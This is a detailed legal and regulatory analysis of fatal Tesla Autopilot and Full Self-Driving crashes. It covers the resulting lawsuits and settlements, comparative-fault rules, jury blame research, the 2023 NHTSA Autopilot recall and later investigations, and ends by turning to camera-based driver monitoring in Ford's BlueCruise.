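On the morning of 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, was driving his Model X to work on US-101 in Mountain View. Autopilot had been on for nearly nineteen minutes and was following another car. To his left, an exit lane split off from the highway, separated from it by a widening strip of empty pavement that ended at a concrete barrier. One of the painted lines along the strip had faded.

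According to the federal crash report, NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), Autosteer turned the car left into the strip 5.9 seconds before impact. Two seconds later the system no longer detected a car ahead, so the cruise control began to accelerate from 62 mph towards the 75 mph Huang had set. The car hit the crash cushion in front of the barrier at 71 mph. Huang had neither braked nor steered. The collision warning and emergency brakes did not respond, because Tesla had not designed them to detect such an object.

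Huang's car steered itself towards the barrier, whereas the cars in *Benavides* and *Banner* failed to stop for something in their path. This difference makes it easier to argue that a defect caused Huang's crash. Tesla's engineers thought Autosteer had probably either lost track of the lane briefly or followed a clearer line on the far side of the strip.

But a driver who was watching had time to correct the error, and Huang had done so before. He had told his family and a friend that Autopilot pulled towards the barrier at this interchange. Four days before the crash, he texted the friend that it had "almost led me to hit the median again". The NTSB found two similar episodes in the car's log. Each time, Huang had his hands on the wheel and steered back within two seconds.

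These episodes help both sides. They suggest that the steering error was a recurring fault. They also show that Huang knew about the danger at this exact place, which would badly weaken a failure-to-warn claim and strengthen Tesla's argument that he was at fault. It is less clear what Tesla could have learned from them, because the log recorded Huang's corrections but not where he made them, and investigators had to work out the place from his daily routine.

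The NTSB concluded that a game on his phone had most likely distracted him, which would explain why he did not correct the car this time. The game was the frontmost app when he crashed, and the phone had been using about 204 kilobytes of data a minute, which is typical of online play. The same game had been active during his commute on each of the four previous days, with Autopilot on. The data could not show whether he was holding the phone, and his wife said he never played while driving.

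### Fifteen minutes without an alert

The car was poorly equipped to detect an inattentive driver. On a divided highway, above 45 mph and behind another car, it gave the first alert only after three minutes without detecting hands on the wheel. At Huang's speed, it would travel more than three miles in that time. Earlier in the trip he had received two visual alerts, one of which was followed by a chime. He received none in the last fifteen minutes, although the sensor several times detected no hands for more than ten seconds. It also detected no hands during the last six seconds.

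The NTSB repeated its earlier criticism of steering-force sensors and listed the car's monitoring of the driver as a contributing cause of the crash, because it "facilitated the driver's complacency and inattentiveness". A jury could not legally have seen that conclusion, so the family's lawyers would have had to prove it with their own experts.

They would also have needed an alternative design that would have helped Huang, and shorter alert times might not have been enough. United Nations rules that apply in Europe require a visual alert within 15 seconds, and Tesla told investigators that it designed its European cars to comply, which is good evidence that a shorter wait was feasible. But the car had gone only six seconds without detecting Huang's hands on the wheel when he crashed, so a 15-second alert could have helped only by persuading him to put the phone away some minutes earlier.

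A camera would have worked better if Huang was looking down at the phone. The car could also have warned him about the steering instead of his hands. In June 2018 Tesla released software that immediately alerts a driver whose hands are off the wheel if the car detects unusual lane lines. The NTSB did not know whether this would have prevented the crash. Huang would have had less than six seconds to look up, understand the problem and steer, though he had needed no more than two when he was already holding the wheel.

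### Tesla's defence and the settlement

Tesla publicly blamed Huang within three weeks. In a statement reprinted in *Tesla Blames Driver in Latest Fatal Model X Crash* (Korosec, 2018), it wrote that Huang knew Autopilot was unreliable at that spot, had several hundred feet of visibility, and must have been inattentive "despite the car providing multiple warnings". This was misleading because the car had been silent for the fifteen minutes before the crash. Tesla had been more careful in March, when it wrote that the warnings came "earlier in the drive" (Los Angeles Times, 2018).

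Tesla added that moral and legal liability both rest on a "broken promise", and that it had broken none. This view of liability fairly describes some claims, including those about misleading marketing, but not design defect claims, because a maker can be liable for an unreasonably dangerous design without having promised anything.

As the trial approached, the two sides disputed whether Huang had been using his phone. According to *Family of Apple engineer killed in EV crash* (Graf, 2024), Tesla obtained a sworn statement from an Apple engineering manager that the phone's data "suggests possible user interaction". The family's lawyers replied that an open app did not prove Huang was playing.

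The lawyers also had a March 2016 email from Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, to the head of its automated-driving programme, copied to Elon Musk. McNeill wrote that he had become so comfortable with Autopilot that he missed exits while "immersed in emails or calls", Reuters reported. According to Carrier Management (2024), the lawyers cited the email when they asked a Tesla witness whether the company knew that drivers would not watch the road. The email is strong evidence that Tesla could foresee this misuse, because its own president had admitted to it. It also helps Tesla's defence, because McNeill acknowledged in the same sentence that this was "not a recommended use", which shows that a driver who knows the rule, as Huang did, can still break it.

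A jury might also have had to consider the state of California's fault. Another car had crushed the crash cushion eleven days earlier, and nobody had replaced it. The NTSB thought Huang would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working. Any fault jurors assigned to the state would have left less to divide between Huang and Tesla.

Tesla settled for an undisclosed sum in April 2024, the day before the trial was due to start, according to Fortune's *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer* (2024). Axios' *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot crash lawsuit* (2024) reported that this appeared to be the first time the company had settled a case about its driver assistance.

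### Two verdicts for Tesla

Tesla had some reason to be confident, because it had won both of its Autopilot trials in 2023. Justine Hsu was the plaintiff in the first. In 2019 she was using Autopilot in stop-and-go traffic on a street in Arcadia when her Model S swerved into the concrete median at 20 to 30 mph, according to Marquette University Law School. The airbag broke her jaw and knocked out several teeth. She asked for more than $3 million, alleging that both Autopilot and the airbag were defectively designed. She also claimed negligence, fraud and breach of contract, according to *Driver who claimed Tesla's Autopilot caused a crash* (Nayak and Schneider, 2023).

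Tesla replied that it had told owners in the manual not to use Autopilot on city streets. In April 2023 the jury found that neither Autopilot nor the airbag had failed to perform safely, and awarded Hsu nothing (Semafor, *Jury sides with Tesla in Autopilot crash case*, 2023). It also found that Tesla had not intentionally failed to disclose facts. Jurors said afterwards that Tesla had clearly warned that the car did not drive itself, and blamed distraction for the crash (Carrier Management, 2023). Hsu's lawyer objected that the car had warned her less than a second before it hit the median, according to CarExpert.

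The second trial concerned Micah Lee, who died in 2019 when his Model 3 left a highway east of Los Angeles at 65 mph, hit a palm tree and caught fire. His passengers, Lindsay Molander and her eight-year-old son, survived with serious injuries and asked for $400 million plus punitive damages. They argued that a manufacturing defect had made Autopilot swerve. According to Fortune (2023), Tesla answered that Lee had been drinking and that there was no evidence that Autopilot was on. Tests found alcohol in his blood, but less than the legal limit, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Autopilot Tech Found Not to Blame in Fatal Crash*.

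In October 2023, on the fourth day of deliberations, the jury found by nine votes to three that the car had no manufacturing defect (Carrier Management (2023)). Nine votes is the minimum that California requires in a civil case. The passengers had originally complained of negligent design and marketing as well, according to KTVU's *Tesla wins jury trial over autopilot in fatal California crash*, but Automotive Dive reported that the jurors did not evaluate whether the design was defective. (Daily Journal's *Tesla wins defense verdict in nation's 1st Autopilot wrongful death trial* (2023) describes the claim as one about design, which conflicts with the other reports.)

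The *Lee* verdict therefore decides almost nothing about driver monitoring. Inadequate monitoring shared by every Tesla would not be a manufacturing defect in Lee's car. If Autopilot was off, as Tesla suggested, its monitoring did not matter to the crash.

*Hsu* comes closer, because the jurors considered distraction and warnings, but they mainly praised Tesla for telling drivers what Autopilot was. Clear instructions are a good answer to a failure-to-warn claim, but a weaker one to the argument that a maker who expects drivers to ignore instructions should build a car that detects when they do. Neither Hsu nor Lee's passengers built a case around a long record of ignored alerts like McGee's, and both trials ended before the December 2023 recall. The *Hsu* verdict did not bind later juries, though lawyers on both sides could learn from it, as Dealerfloor reported.

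### Mendoza and the name "Autopilot"

At about four in the morning on 18 February 2023, Genesis Mendoza Martinez was driving a 2014 Model S on Interstate 680 in California with his brother Caleb beside him. A fire engine with flashing lights was parked diagonally across the road to protect the scene of an earlier accident. The car hit it at about 70 mph, killing Genesis and seriously injuring Caleb. Autopilot had been on for about twelve minutes, and Genesis had generally kept a hand on the wheel, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case*. As in *Benavides*, the car could not use a hand on the wheel to determine where the driver was looking.

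Tesla usually argues that such a driver should have known better because the company had told him to watch the road. The Mendozas answered with a misrepresentation claim, alleging that Genesis trusted the car too much because Tesla had misled him about what the car could do. If that is right, his mistaken trust is part of the harm Tesla did, so Tesla cannot use it as a defence.

In May 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let this claim go ahead in *Mendoza v. Tesla, Inc* (2025). He was judging only whether the complaint, if true, described a valid claim. He held that the name "Autopilot" was "plausibly misleading", especially since the family alleged that Tesla employees had worried about the name and that German regulators had asked for a different one.

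He also held that several of Musk's statements could support a claim. In 2016, for example, Musk had called Autopilot "probably better" than a person at the wheel and had described autonomous driving as "basically a solved problem". The car was two years older than those remarks, but Tesla could improve it by remote update, so a listener might reasonably think they applied to it. Courts do not normally treat predictions as fraud, but Chhabria held that Musk's could qualify because the chief executive of a large carmaker could seem to have special knowledge of what was coming.

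The harder part is proving reliance. A person who sues over a misleading statement has to show that it influenced them, and the complaint identified only the name as something Genesis had relied on. The family argued that Tesla's statements formed one long advertising campaign, so they did not need to show which ones he had relied on. Chhabria was not persuaded that the statements all carried the same message, because they were made over six years in which the technology changed quickly. To use any statement besides the name, the family would have needed evidence that Genesis relied on it. He could not testify, so that evidence would have had to come from his messages or from people who knew him.

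Lambert (2026), in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, describes the ruling as setting up a trial in which years of Musk's promises would become evidence. Chhabria dismissed a separate claim that Tesla had concealed facts, because the family had not shown that Tesla had a duty to disclose them, but he let the family try again.

Tesla's warnings remain an obstacle for any claim like this, though two other decisions suggest different outcomes. In August 2025 another judge of the same court allowed a class action by people who had paid for Full Self-Driving, a more advanced Tesla package. Tesla argued that its manuals and contracts made clear that the technology only assisted the driver. According to *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, the judge answered that those documents described what the cars could do at the time, while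 the buyers complained about a promise that the hardware would later be able to drive by itself.

That reasoning only partly helps the Mendozas. A warning to stay alert doesn't contradict a claim that Autopilot drives better than a person, and a driver might believe both, as McGee did. But the warning concerns the car's present abilities, and those matter in a crash. In December 2025 a federal appeals court rejected investors' claims over Musk's statements, partly because Tesla had said that its technology needed a "fully attentive driver", according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025). The court took Musk to mean that a driver was safer with the technology than without it.

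A misrepresentation claim is also stronger for some drivers than for others. Huang's family accused Tesla of exaggerating what Autopilot could do, but Huang had told them it was unreliable at the place where he died, so it would have been difficult to show that marketing had persuaded him otherwise. Genesis had no similar experience of Autopilot being unreliable around fire engines, as far as the reports of his case show.

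Proving deliberate deception may help a driver greatly, because courts are generally reluctant to let a deceiver pay less by arguing that the victim was gullible. A jury might still reduce the damages for other carelessness, such as playing a game while driving. No jury decided these questions in Mendoza, because Tesla settled on confidential terms in September 2026, less than two months before the trial.

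### A driver who is 67% at fault

The same division of fault can affect two people in the same car differently, as the Mendoza brothers' case illustrates. Suppose a jury had found the car defective, put 67% of the fault on Genesis and 33% on Tesla, as in *Benavides*, and valued each brother's loss at $10 million. Caleb was a passenger with no fault of his own, so he would collect Tesla's share, $3.3 million, in any state. Genesis's family would also collect $3.3 million in a state with pure comparative fault, but nothing in a state that bars claimants who are mostly to blame. His relatives did nothing wrong either, but a claim over a death is generally subject to the dead person's share of the fault.

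The table varies Genesis's share, assuming that Tesla pays only its own part.

| Driver's share of fault | Passenger collects from the maker | Driver's family collects, pure rule | Driver's family collects, modified rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | $6.7 million | $6.7 million | $6.7 million |
| 49% | $5.1 million | $5.1 million | $5.1 million |
| 51% | $4.9 million | $4.9 million | $0 |
| 67% | $3.3 million | $3.3 million | $0 |

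Raising the driver's share of fault from 49% to 51% costs a passenger $200,000 and the driver's family $5.1 million. The modified rule therefore gives a maker a strong incentive to spend money proving that a driver had a game open or had been drinking.

Most states have such a cut-off, and Marquette University Law School concludes that a typical driver with the *Benavides* percentages would collect nothing. California uses the pure rule, so Huang's family, Hsu and the Mendozas did not face this risk. Florida also used the pure rule when McGee crashed. If he had suffered Angulo's $70 million loss himself, he could have recovered 33% of it ($23.1 million) under that rule, but nothing under the cut-off Florida adopted in 2023.

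The cut-off is meant to stop people from profiting from harm that was mainly their own doing. That aim is defensible, but the cut-off also weakens the maker's incentive to protect drivers. If ten crashes involved the same defect, the same fault percentages and a loss of $10 million each, eight to drivers and two to bystanders, the maker would owe $33 million in a state with the pure rule and $6.6 million in a state with the modified one, for an equally bad design.

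### How people blame a human and a machine

A few percentage points of blame can decide whether a driver gets any compensation, so it matters whether people tend to blame the human. Psychologists tested this before any jury had decided an Autopilot case. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) gave people short stories in which a car with two "drivers" kills a pedestrian. One drives, and the other is supposed to watch and step in. Either can be a human or a machine. Participants rated how much each was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it.

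In some stories, only one driver made a mistake, by swerving into the pedestrian when the other was steering safely. People blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. In other stories, both drivers failed, the first by continuing to head for the pedestrian and the second by doing nothing. People blamed the machine less than the human in these stories, which resemble the crashes of Huang, McGee and Mendoza.

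The 786 participants in the first study blamed a machine driver less, on average, when a human was supervising it than when another machine was, even though it did exactly the same thing in both stories. Its average blame rating was 57 with a human supervisor and 68 with a machine supervisor. In the second study, a machine with a human supervisor received 60, and a fully autonomous car received 76. People rated humans and machines as equally competent, so they did not seem to be excusing the machine as less able.

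The gap between human and machine disappeared in a third study, of 586 people, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. The ratings for the machine combined blame for the car with blame for its maker, whereas a product liability claim is about the maker's choices.

Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient towards makers of cars that share control with a person, and that federal rules might be needed. Two years later, Marchant and Bazzi predicted in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* that jurors would be particularly harsh on automated vehicles and would award more punitive damages. The predictions are more compatible than they look, because Marchant and Bazzi were mainly concerned with fully autonomous cars, which also received the most blame in the experiments.

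Survey answers are still a rough guide to verdicts. A participant reads a few sentences and rates each driver separately, so both can score highly. Jurors hear weeks of evidence about the company's emails, tests and earlier crashes, argue with one another, and must make the shares of fault add up to 100%. They must also find a defect before they divide fault at all. They see only cases that don't settle, and *Huang* and *Mendoza* both settled.

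The second study's figures imply a rating of about 70 for a human who fails to correct a machine and 60 for the machine. Crudely scaled to 100%, that is 54% for the human and 46% for the machine. The *Benavides* jury gave McGee 67%, but unlike the people in the stories, he had also been speeding and had dropped a phone. The *Hsu* jurors, who blamed distraction, also fit the pattern. Yet the *Benavides* jury imposed $200 million in punitive damages as well, so a jury that blames the driver more can still punish the maker heavily. The tendency to blame the human more would most hurt an injured driver in a state with a cut-off, where even a 54% share is enough to prevent any recovery.

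## The Autopilot recall: a regulator treats driver inattention as a defect

In December 2023, twenty months before the *Benavides* verdict, Tesla recalled about two million cars because their controls might not stop drivers from misusing Autopilot. NHTSA investigators had spent more than two years examining Autopilot crashes and wanted a recall. Tesla agreed to one without a court order, though it did not accept their analysis.

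### How a recall differs from a lawsuit

A lawsuit like *Benavides* is about compensation for one crash. A recall compensates nobody, but it requires the carmaker to fix every affected car, including those that have never crashed. The carmaker usually decides to recall the cars itself. Under the federal Safety Act, a carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, notify the owners and fix the cars for free. If the carmaker won't do this, NHTSA can order a recall. If it still refuses, the dispute goes to federal court, where the government must prove the defect.

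The Act's definition of a defect is broad and rather circular, including "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material". A defect requires a recall only if it also poses an unreasonable risk to safety. NHTSA does not have to satisfy the consumer-expectations or risk-utility test, show that the defect caused a particular injury, or divide fault between driver and maker. A driver's mistake can reduce what the maker pays in a lawsuit, but in a recall the main question is whether the maker should have expected the mistake.

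### Overloaded trucks and broken steering

That question goes back to a dispute over truck wheels. In 1969 General Motors (GM) admitted that a "significant" number of wheels had failed on some of its trucks, according to the trial court's opinion in *United States v. General Motors Corporation*. GM blamed the failures solely on owners who overloaded the trucks, but still warned owners of a serious risk under heavy loads, such as when a truck carried a camper over the cab.

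The case reached the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Its decision, *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), usually called *Wheels*, became the leading one on what counts as a defect. The trial court in Washington later summarised the rule in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987). The government must first show that the defect caused a significant number of vehicles to fail, which means more than a trivial number but not necessarily a large percentage of the total. The maker can then argue that owners abused or neglected their vehicles, but this is a defence only if the abuse was unforeseeable. For example, a company that sells trucks to people who like camping can foresee that some of them will overload their trucks.

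Two years later, in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (D.C. Cir. 1977), the same appeals court considered a steering part in old Cadillacs, the pitman arm. GM had sold six times as many replacement arms for the 1959 and 1960 models as for those of neighbouring years. The majority decided that the government should have won without a trial, both on whether there was a defect and on whether it affected safety. Judge Leventhal wrote separately and would have ordered a new trial.

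No broken part caused the Autopilot crashes, which might have helped Tesla if it had fought the recall in court. In *United States v. General Motors* (1988), cars had allegedly skidded because their rear wheels locked under braking. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the government, contrasting the many broken parts in the two earlier cases with mere "circumstantial evidence of performance failure". Tesla could have argued that a crash by an inattentive driver is equally ambiguous, since inattentive drivers crash ordinary cars too. NHTSA could have replied that the Teslas had recorded many of their own crashes.

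### Sorting 956 crashes

NHTSA began its inquiry in August 2021 with eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and parked emergency vehicles. It upgraded the inquiry in June 2022, under the number EA22-002, and reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. The table uses the categories from NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
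|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip and left the road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver cancelled Autosteer, apparently without realising | 111 | 0 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully on, or crash unrelated | 81 | 7 |
| Car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
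| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA based its conclusions on the 467 crashes in the first three groups and set the other 489 aside. The frontal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA also reports 49 injuries, all from the 143 frontal crashes it studied in most detail. It gives no injury figure for the other 68, so the real number of injuries is probably higher.

For 109 of those 143 crashes, investigators could measure how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. That time was at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five in 42, and less than two in 8. At 70 mph a car covers about 510 feet in five seconds, which is enough to react and stop on a dry road. In 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked in the last second or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all.

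These drivers had still met the car's requirements for showing engagement, as McGee had with one hand on the wheel. In July 2023, seven years after Joshua Brown's death, a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a lorry turning across a rural highway. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time.

Drivers made a different mistake in the 111 crashes that happened after Autosteer was cancelled. They were wrong about what the car was doing, which engineers call mode confusion. Turning the wheel hard enough switched off Autosteer but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. In 43 of the 55 such crashes that investigators studied in detail, the impact came less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

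The 145 crashes on slippery roads are the weakest evidence of inattention. A car that loses grip usually leaves its lane almost at once, so even an attentive driver might not have prevented the crash. NHTSA counted these crashes because drivers were using Autopilot in conditions that Tesla advised against.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the investigation, described a "mismatch" between weak checks on the driver and a system that did a great deal and was easy to switch on. It concluded that this mismatch led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". When a driver adjusted the steering by hand, the other makers' Level 2 systems that NHTSA tested paused and then resumed by themselves, whereas Autopilot resisted the driver and then switched its steering off. NHTSA thought this discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving, and that the name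 "Autopilot" encouraged them to trust the car too much.

NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it combined weak driver monitoring with permissive operation. This partly answers Tesla's defence in *Benavides* that hardly any carmaker used a geofence in 2019. A car that works almost anywhere needs better monitoring than one with a geofence. Other carmakers may have had less need for a geofence if their systems kept drivers involved.

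### What the crash data leave out

Tesla does not learn of every Autopilot crash, or even every severe one. Its cars need a mobile connection and an undamaged antenna to report a crash, and Tesla mostly receives data when an airbag or similar device has deployed. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. The 956 crashes are therefore an incomplete sample, and Tesla's published safety statistics, which typically count miles driven per deployment, are incomplete for the same reason.

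The gaps also make comparisons with other carmakers unreliable. Most of them relied on customers to report crashes, so Tesla might have had more crashes on record because its cars transmit data. NHTSA says it therefore did not rely on a simple comparison of counts. It also depended mainly on Tesla's descriptions of the 510 most recent crashes, and had video and logs for only some of them.

NHTSA also did not have a reliable crash rate. To find out whether Autopilot makes crashes more common, researchers would need to know how many miles people drove with it on, and how often similar drivers crashed on similar roads with it off. The 467 crashes amount to about one per 4,350 recalled cars over more than five years, which could be many or few depending on the mileage.

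*Wheels* required only a significant number of failures, not such a rate, so the defect finding is defensible without one. But the missing rate matters in a lawsuit. When 59 drivers miss a hazard that was visible for five seconds or more, it is fair to infer that they weren't watching. It is harder to show that they would have watched if they had been steering themselves. The *Benavides* jurors had to consider that question about McGee.

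### Five changes by software update

Tesla wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances. It estimated that all 2,031,220 recalled cars had the defect. Tesla wrote that it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and was acting voluntarily to resolve the investigation.

Tesla sent the remedy to the cars as a software update, so owners did not have to visit a garage. NHTSA listed five changes in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

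| Problem | Tesla's change | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers think Autosteer is on when it is off | With an optional one-pull control, turning the wheel also cancels the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably | Off by default in cars already on the road; drivers can change it, even while moving |
| Autopilot works off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs | It still works off the highway |
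| Drivers disengage as soon as they switch it on | Closer monitoring in the first moments | Tesla later changed the sensitivity |
| Drivers disengage during the trip | One-week suspension after three or five lockouts, depending on whether a cabin camera is available | Drivers first have to collect the lockouts |
| Alerts are hard to notice | Larger text, higher on the screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

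The week-long suspension resembles what Moore proposed in *Benavides*. McGee, with 23 lockouts, would have exceeded either threshold. The weakness of both measures is that they depend on the car detecting the inattention.

Tesla did not limit Autopilot to controlled-access highways, the roads it says it designed Autosteer for. This is the most obvious omission, because the NTSB had recommended such a limit six years earlier.

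### Did the remedy work?

NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and on the same day opened another, numbered RQ24009, into whether the recall had worked. In *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the agency cited 20 crashes of cars that already had the new software. Nine were frontal collisions, six happened on slippery roads, and five happened after Autosteer was cancelled. None caused a reported injury. These crashes show that all three types continued after the software update, but they do not show that the remedy failed, because nobody knows how many crashes it prevented.

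NHTSA tested the old and new software with the cabin camera covered and could not find any difference in when the warnings began. Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy". The test does not quite prove this, since it examined only one part of the remedy and only with the camera covered, but it suggests that a driver could avoid much of the improvement by taping over the camera.

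NHTSA also asked Tesla why it had released two other updates outside the recall, one to reduce skidding on wet roads and one for turn lanes. It requested the information missing from the first investigation, including weekly mileage with Autopilot on and off, before and after the recall update. For each car, it wanted the number and dates of Autopilot lockouts and suspensions.

That last request affects what a maker can be said to know about individual drivers. If Tesla answered it in full, employees had to compile the records of millions of cars, so the company could no longer easily say that a driver's history had stayed in the car's memory. A later plaintiff might still have to show that someone at Tesla understood what the records meant.

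By the end of 2025, Tesla had fixed 2,007,492 cars, almost 99% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure supports Smith's argument that remote updates make precautions cheap, but it measures only how many cars received the software. NHTSA's query into the software's effect is probably still open more than two and a half years after it began, since no public record shows that the agency has closed it.

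### Full Self-Driving

The recall settled nothing about Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 package that also drives on city streets. NHTSA has since investigated FSD separately.

In November 2023, cars crashed in blinding sun glare on an Arizona highway. Johna Story, 71, got out of her vehicle to help direct traffic, and a Tesla Model Y using Full Self-Driving hit her at high speed and killed her. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver. The case had settled on undisclosed terms by 1 July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026), so no court decided how to divide fault when glare may have blinded both the driver and the cameras. Tesla could have cited the earlier crashes as evidence that human drivers could not see either, while the daughter's lawyers could have argued that a car should slow down or warn its driver when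 glare blinds its cameras.

Story's death led NHTSA to open an investigation in October 2024 into how FSD performs in glare, fog and dust. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the cars did not detect the poor visibility, or did not alert the driver, until just before the crash. Tesla had begun work on an update the day after it reported a fatal crash to the agency in June 2024, but thought the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also suspected that limits in Tesla's data had led the company to under-report such crashes. The agency upgraded the investigation to cover about 3.2 million cars. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, such an upgrade typically precedes a recall.

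In October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation, into traffic violations by FSD. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, which involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some cars drove through red lights, and others moved into oncoming lanes. The agency is examining whether drivers had enough time to intervene. In the Autopilot crashes, an attentive driver would often have had five seconds to react. But even an attentive driver may not be able to stop a car that suddenly pulls away from a red light, in which case better driver monitoring would not fix the defect.

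Tesla's public statements have made it less clear what drivers may do. When a driver asked on X whether texting was now possible with FSD version 14.2.1, Elon Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". He also shared a video in which a driver made espresso, leaned back out of reach of the wheel and talked about taking a nap. NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026 whether these and other statements were accurate, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It also asked for a list of every activity Tesla considers acceptable while FSD is on, and every form of misuse Tesla had considered. The answers were due on 12 August.

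Tesla does not appear to have formally changed its rules on phones, and a post by Musk cannot override state laws against texting at the wheel. Public documents do not show whether Tesla has made its monitoring more tolerant of phone use. But a maker will find it hard to call texting unforeseeable after its chief executive has told drivers that they can sometimes do it. Lambert (2026) reported in *Musk promotes blatant Tesla FSD misuse as crash lawyers rejoice* that in September 2026 Musk promoted a video of a 98-year-old man who admitted that he did not watch the road with FSD on.

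Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deadly crashes in federal records in November 2026, but heavy redactions limit what the public can learn about the drivers or the warnings they received.

In a decision reported on 5 December 2026, NHTSA rejected a petition to recall an estimated 2.2 million Tesla cars over sudden acceleration. *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026) reports that the agency found no evidence that the alleged electronic flaw caused the incidents it reviewed. The petition blamed the electronics rather than the way the design influenced drivers, so the refusal does not weaken the reasoning behind the Autopilot recall.

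### The recall as evidence

A plaintiff cannot win a lawsuit just by showing that the maker recalled the car. Tesla's estimate that every recalled car had the defect helps prove that a particular car had it, but the plaintiff still has to connect the defect to the crash. Some crashes of recalled cars have other causes. NHTSA, for example, set aside 165 crashes in which another vehicle was at fault.

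Judges also disagree about when jurors may hear about a recall. A maker's recall report can count as an admission, though Tesla would point out that it disputed NHTSA's analysis in its report. Federal courts can admit NHTSA's findings as the results of an official investigation if the findings seem trustworthy. No statute excludes them the way federal law excludes the NTSB's crash reports. Tesla could challenge their reliability by citing the missing crash rate, or argue that jurors would give a government finding too much weight.

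Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also prevents plaintiffs from using fixes that a maker introduced after their injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Without this rule, a company might hesitate to make its product safer for fear of helping the people suing it. Plaintiffs may still use a later fix for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, if the maker disputes it, proving that a precaution was feasible. A maker facing a case like McGee's can therefore keep most of this evidence out by conceding that a week-long suspension was possible and arguing only that it was unnecessary.

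Some courts do not apply the rule when a regulator forced the maker to act, because the rule is meant to encourage companies to act by choice. Tesla called its recall voluntary, while Fortune reported that NHTSA had demanded it, so each side could cite evidence on whether the recall was forced. State courts have their own versions of the rule, and California's supreme court decided in 1974 that its state's version does not apply to strict liability claims. Walter Huang's family, who sued in a California court, might therefore have been able to show jurors the lane-line alert that Tesla introduced three months after his death.

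The date of the crash can matter more than any of these exceptions, because Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the injury. McGee crashed in 2019, so the rule limited how the *Benavides* plaintiffs could use the 2023 recall. If Mara's car had been among those recalled and she had hit Tom in 2025, the rule would not have excluded evidence of the recall. Tom's lawyer could have used it to argue that the maker had known of the danger for more than a year, and that argument might also support punitive damages.

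The maker would reply that it had already installed the remedy in her car. Tom could cite NHTSA's open query into whether the remedy worked, but that would establish only that the agency has doubts. If NHTSA closed the query without demanding more, that would not prove the car was safe. When NHTSA closed an investigation into sudden braking by Teslas, it wrote that the closure did "not constitute a finding" that no safety defect existed.

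## Ford BlueCruise: what a car can know about its driver, and whether acting on it helps

The *Benavides* plaintiffs argued that Autopilot should have had a geofence and a camera aimed at the driver. The 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E had both. Its Level 2 system, BlueCruise, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on Ford-approved highways as long as a camera detects that they are looking at the road. In early 2024, two of these cars, driving hands-free at more than 70 mph, hit stationary vehicles within eight days of each other, and three people died. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs both crashes, largely from what the cars recorded about their drivers.

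### From a sensor reading to a warning

A steering-force sensor like the one in Mara's car can miss a driver who looks away with a hand on the wheel. It can also trigger a warning for an attentive driver who holds the wheel lightly on a straight road. In Joshua Brown's Tesla, the sensor detected force for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, which suggests his hands were mostly off the wheel.

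BlueCruise uses such a sensor in a second mode, which requires hands on the wheel and works on most roads with suitable lane markings. In both modes it also uses a camera on top of the steering column. Software uses the camera's images to estimate the driver's head position and gaze direction, then works out which zone the driver is looking at, such as the windscreen, the instruments, the centre screen or the floor. It counts the driver as attentive only when they are looking at the windscreen. The estimate can be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees, which is about 2.6 inches at a distance of three feet.

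When the driver has looked elsewhere for five seconds without a break, the warnings escalate:

- A message appears on the dashboard and a chime sounds. A driver who is already looking at the instruments gets only the message at first, and the chime follows three seconds later.
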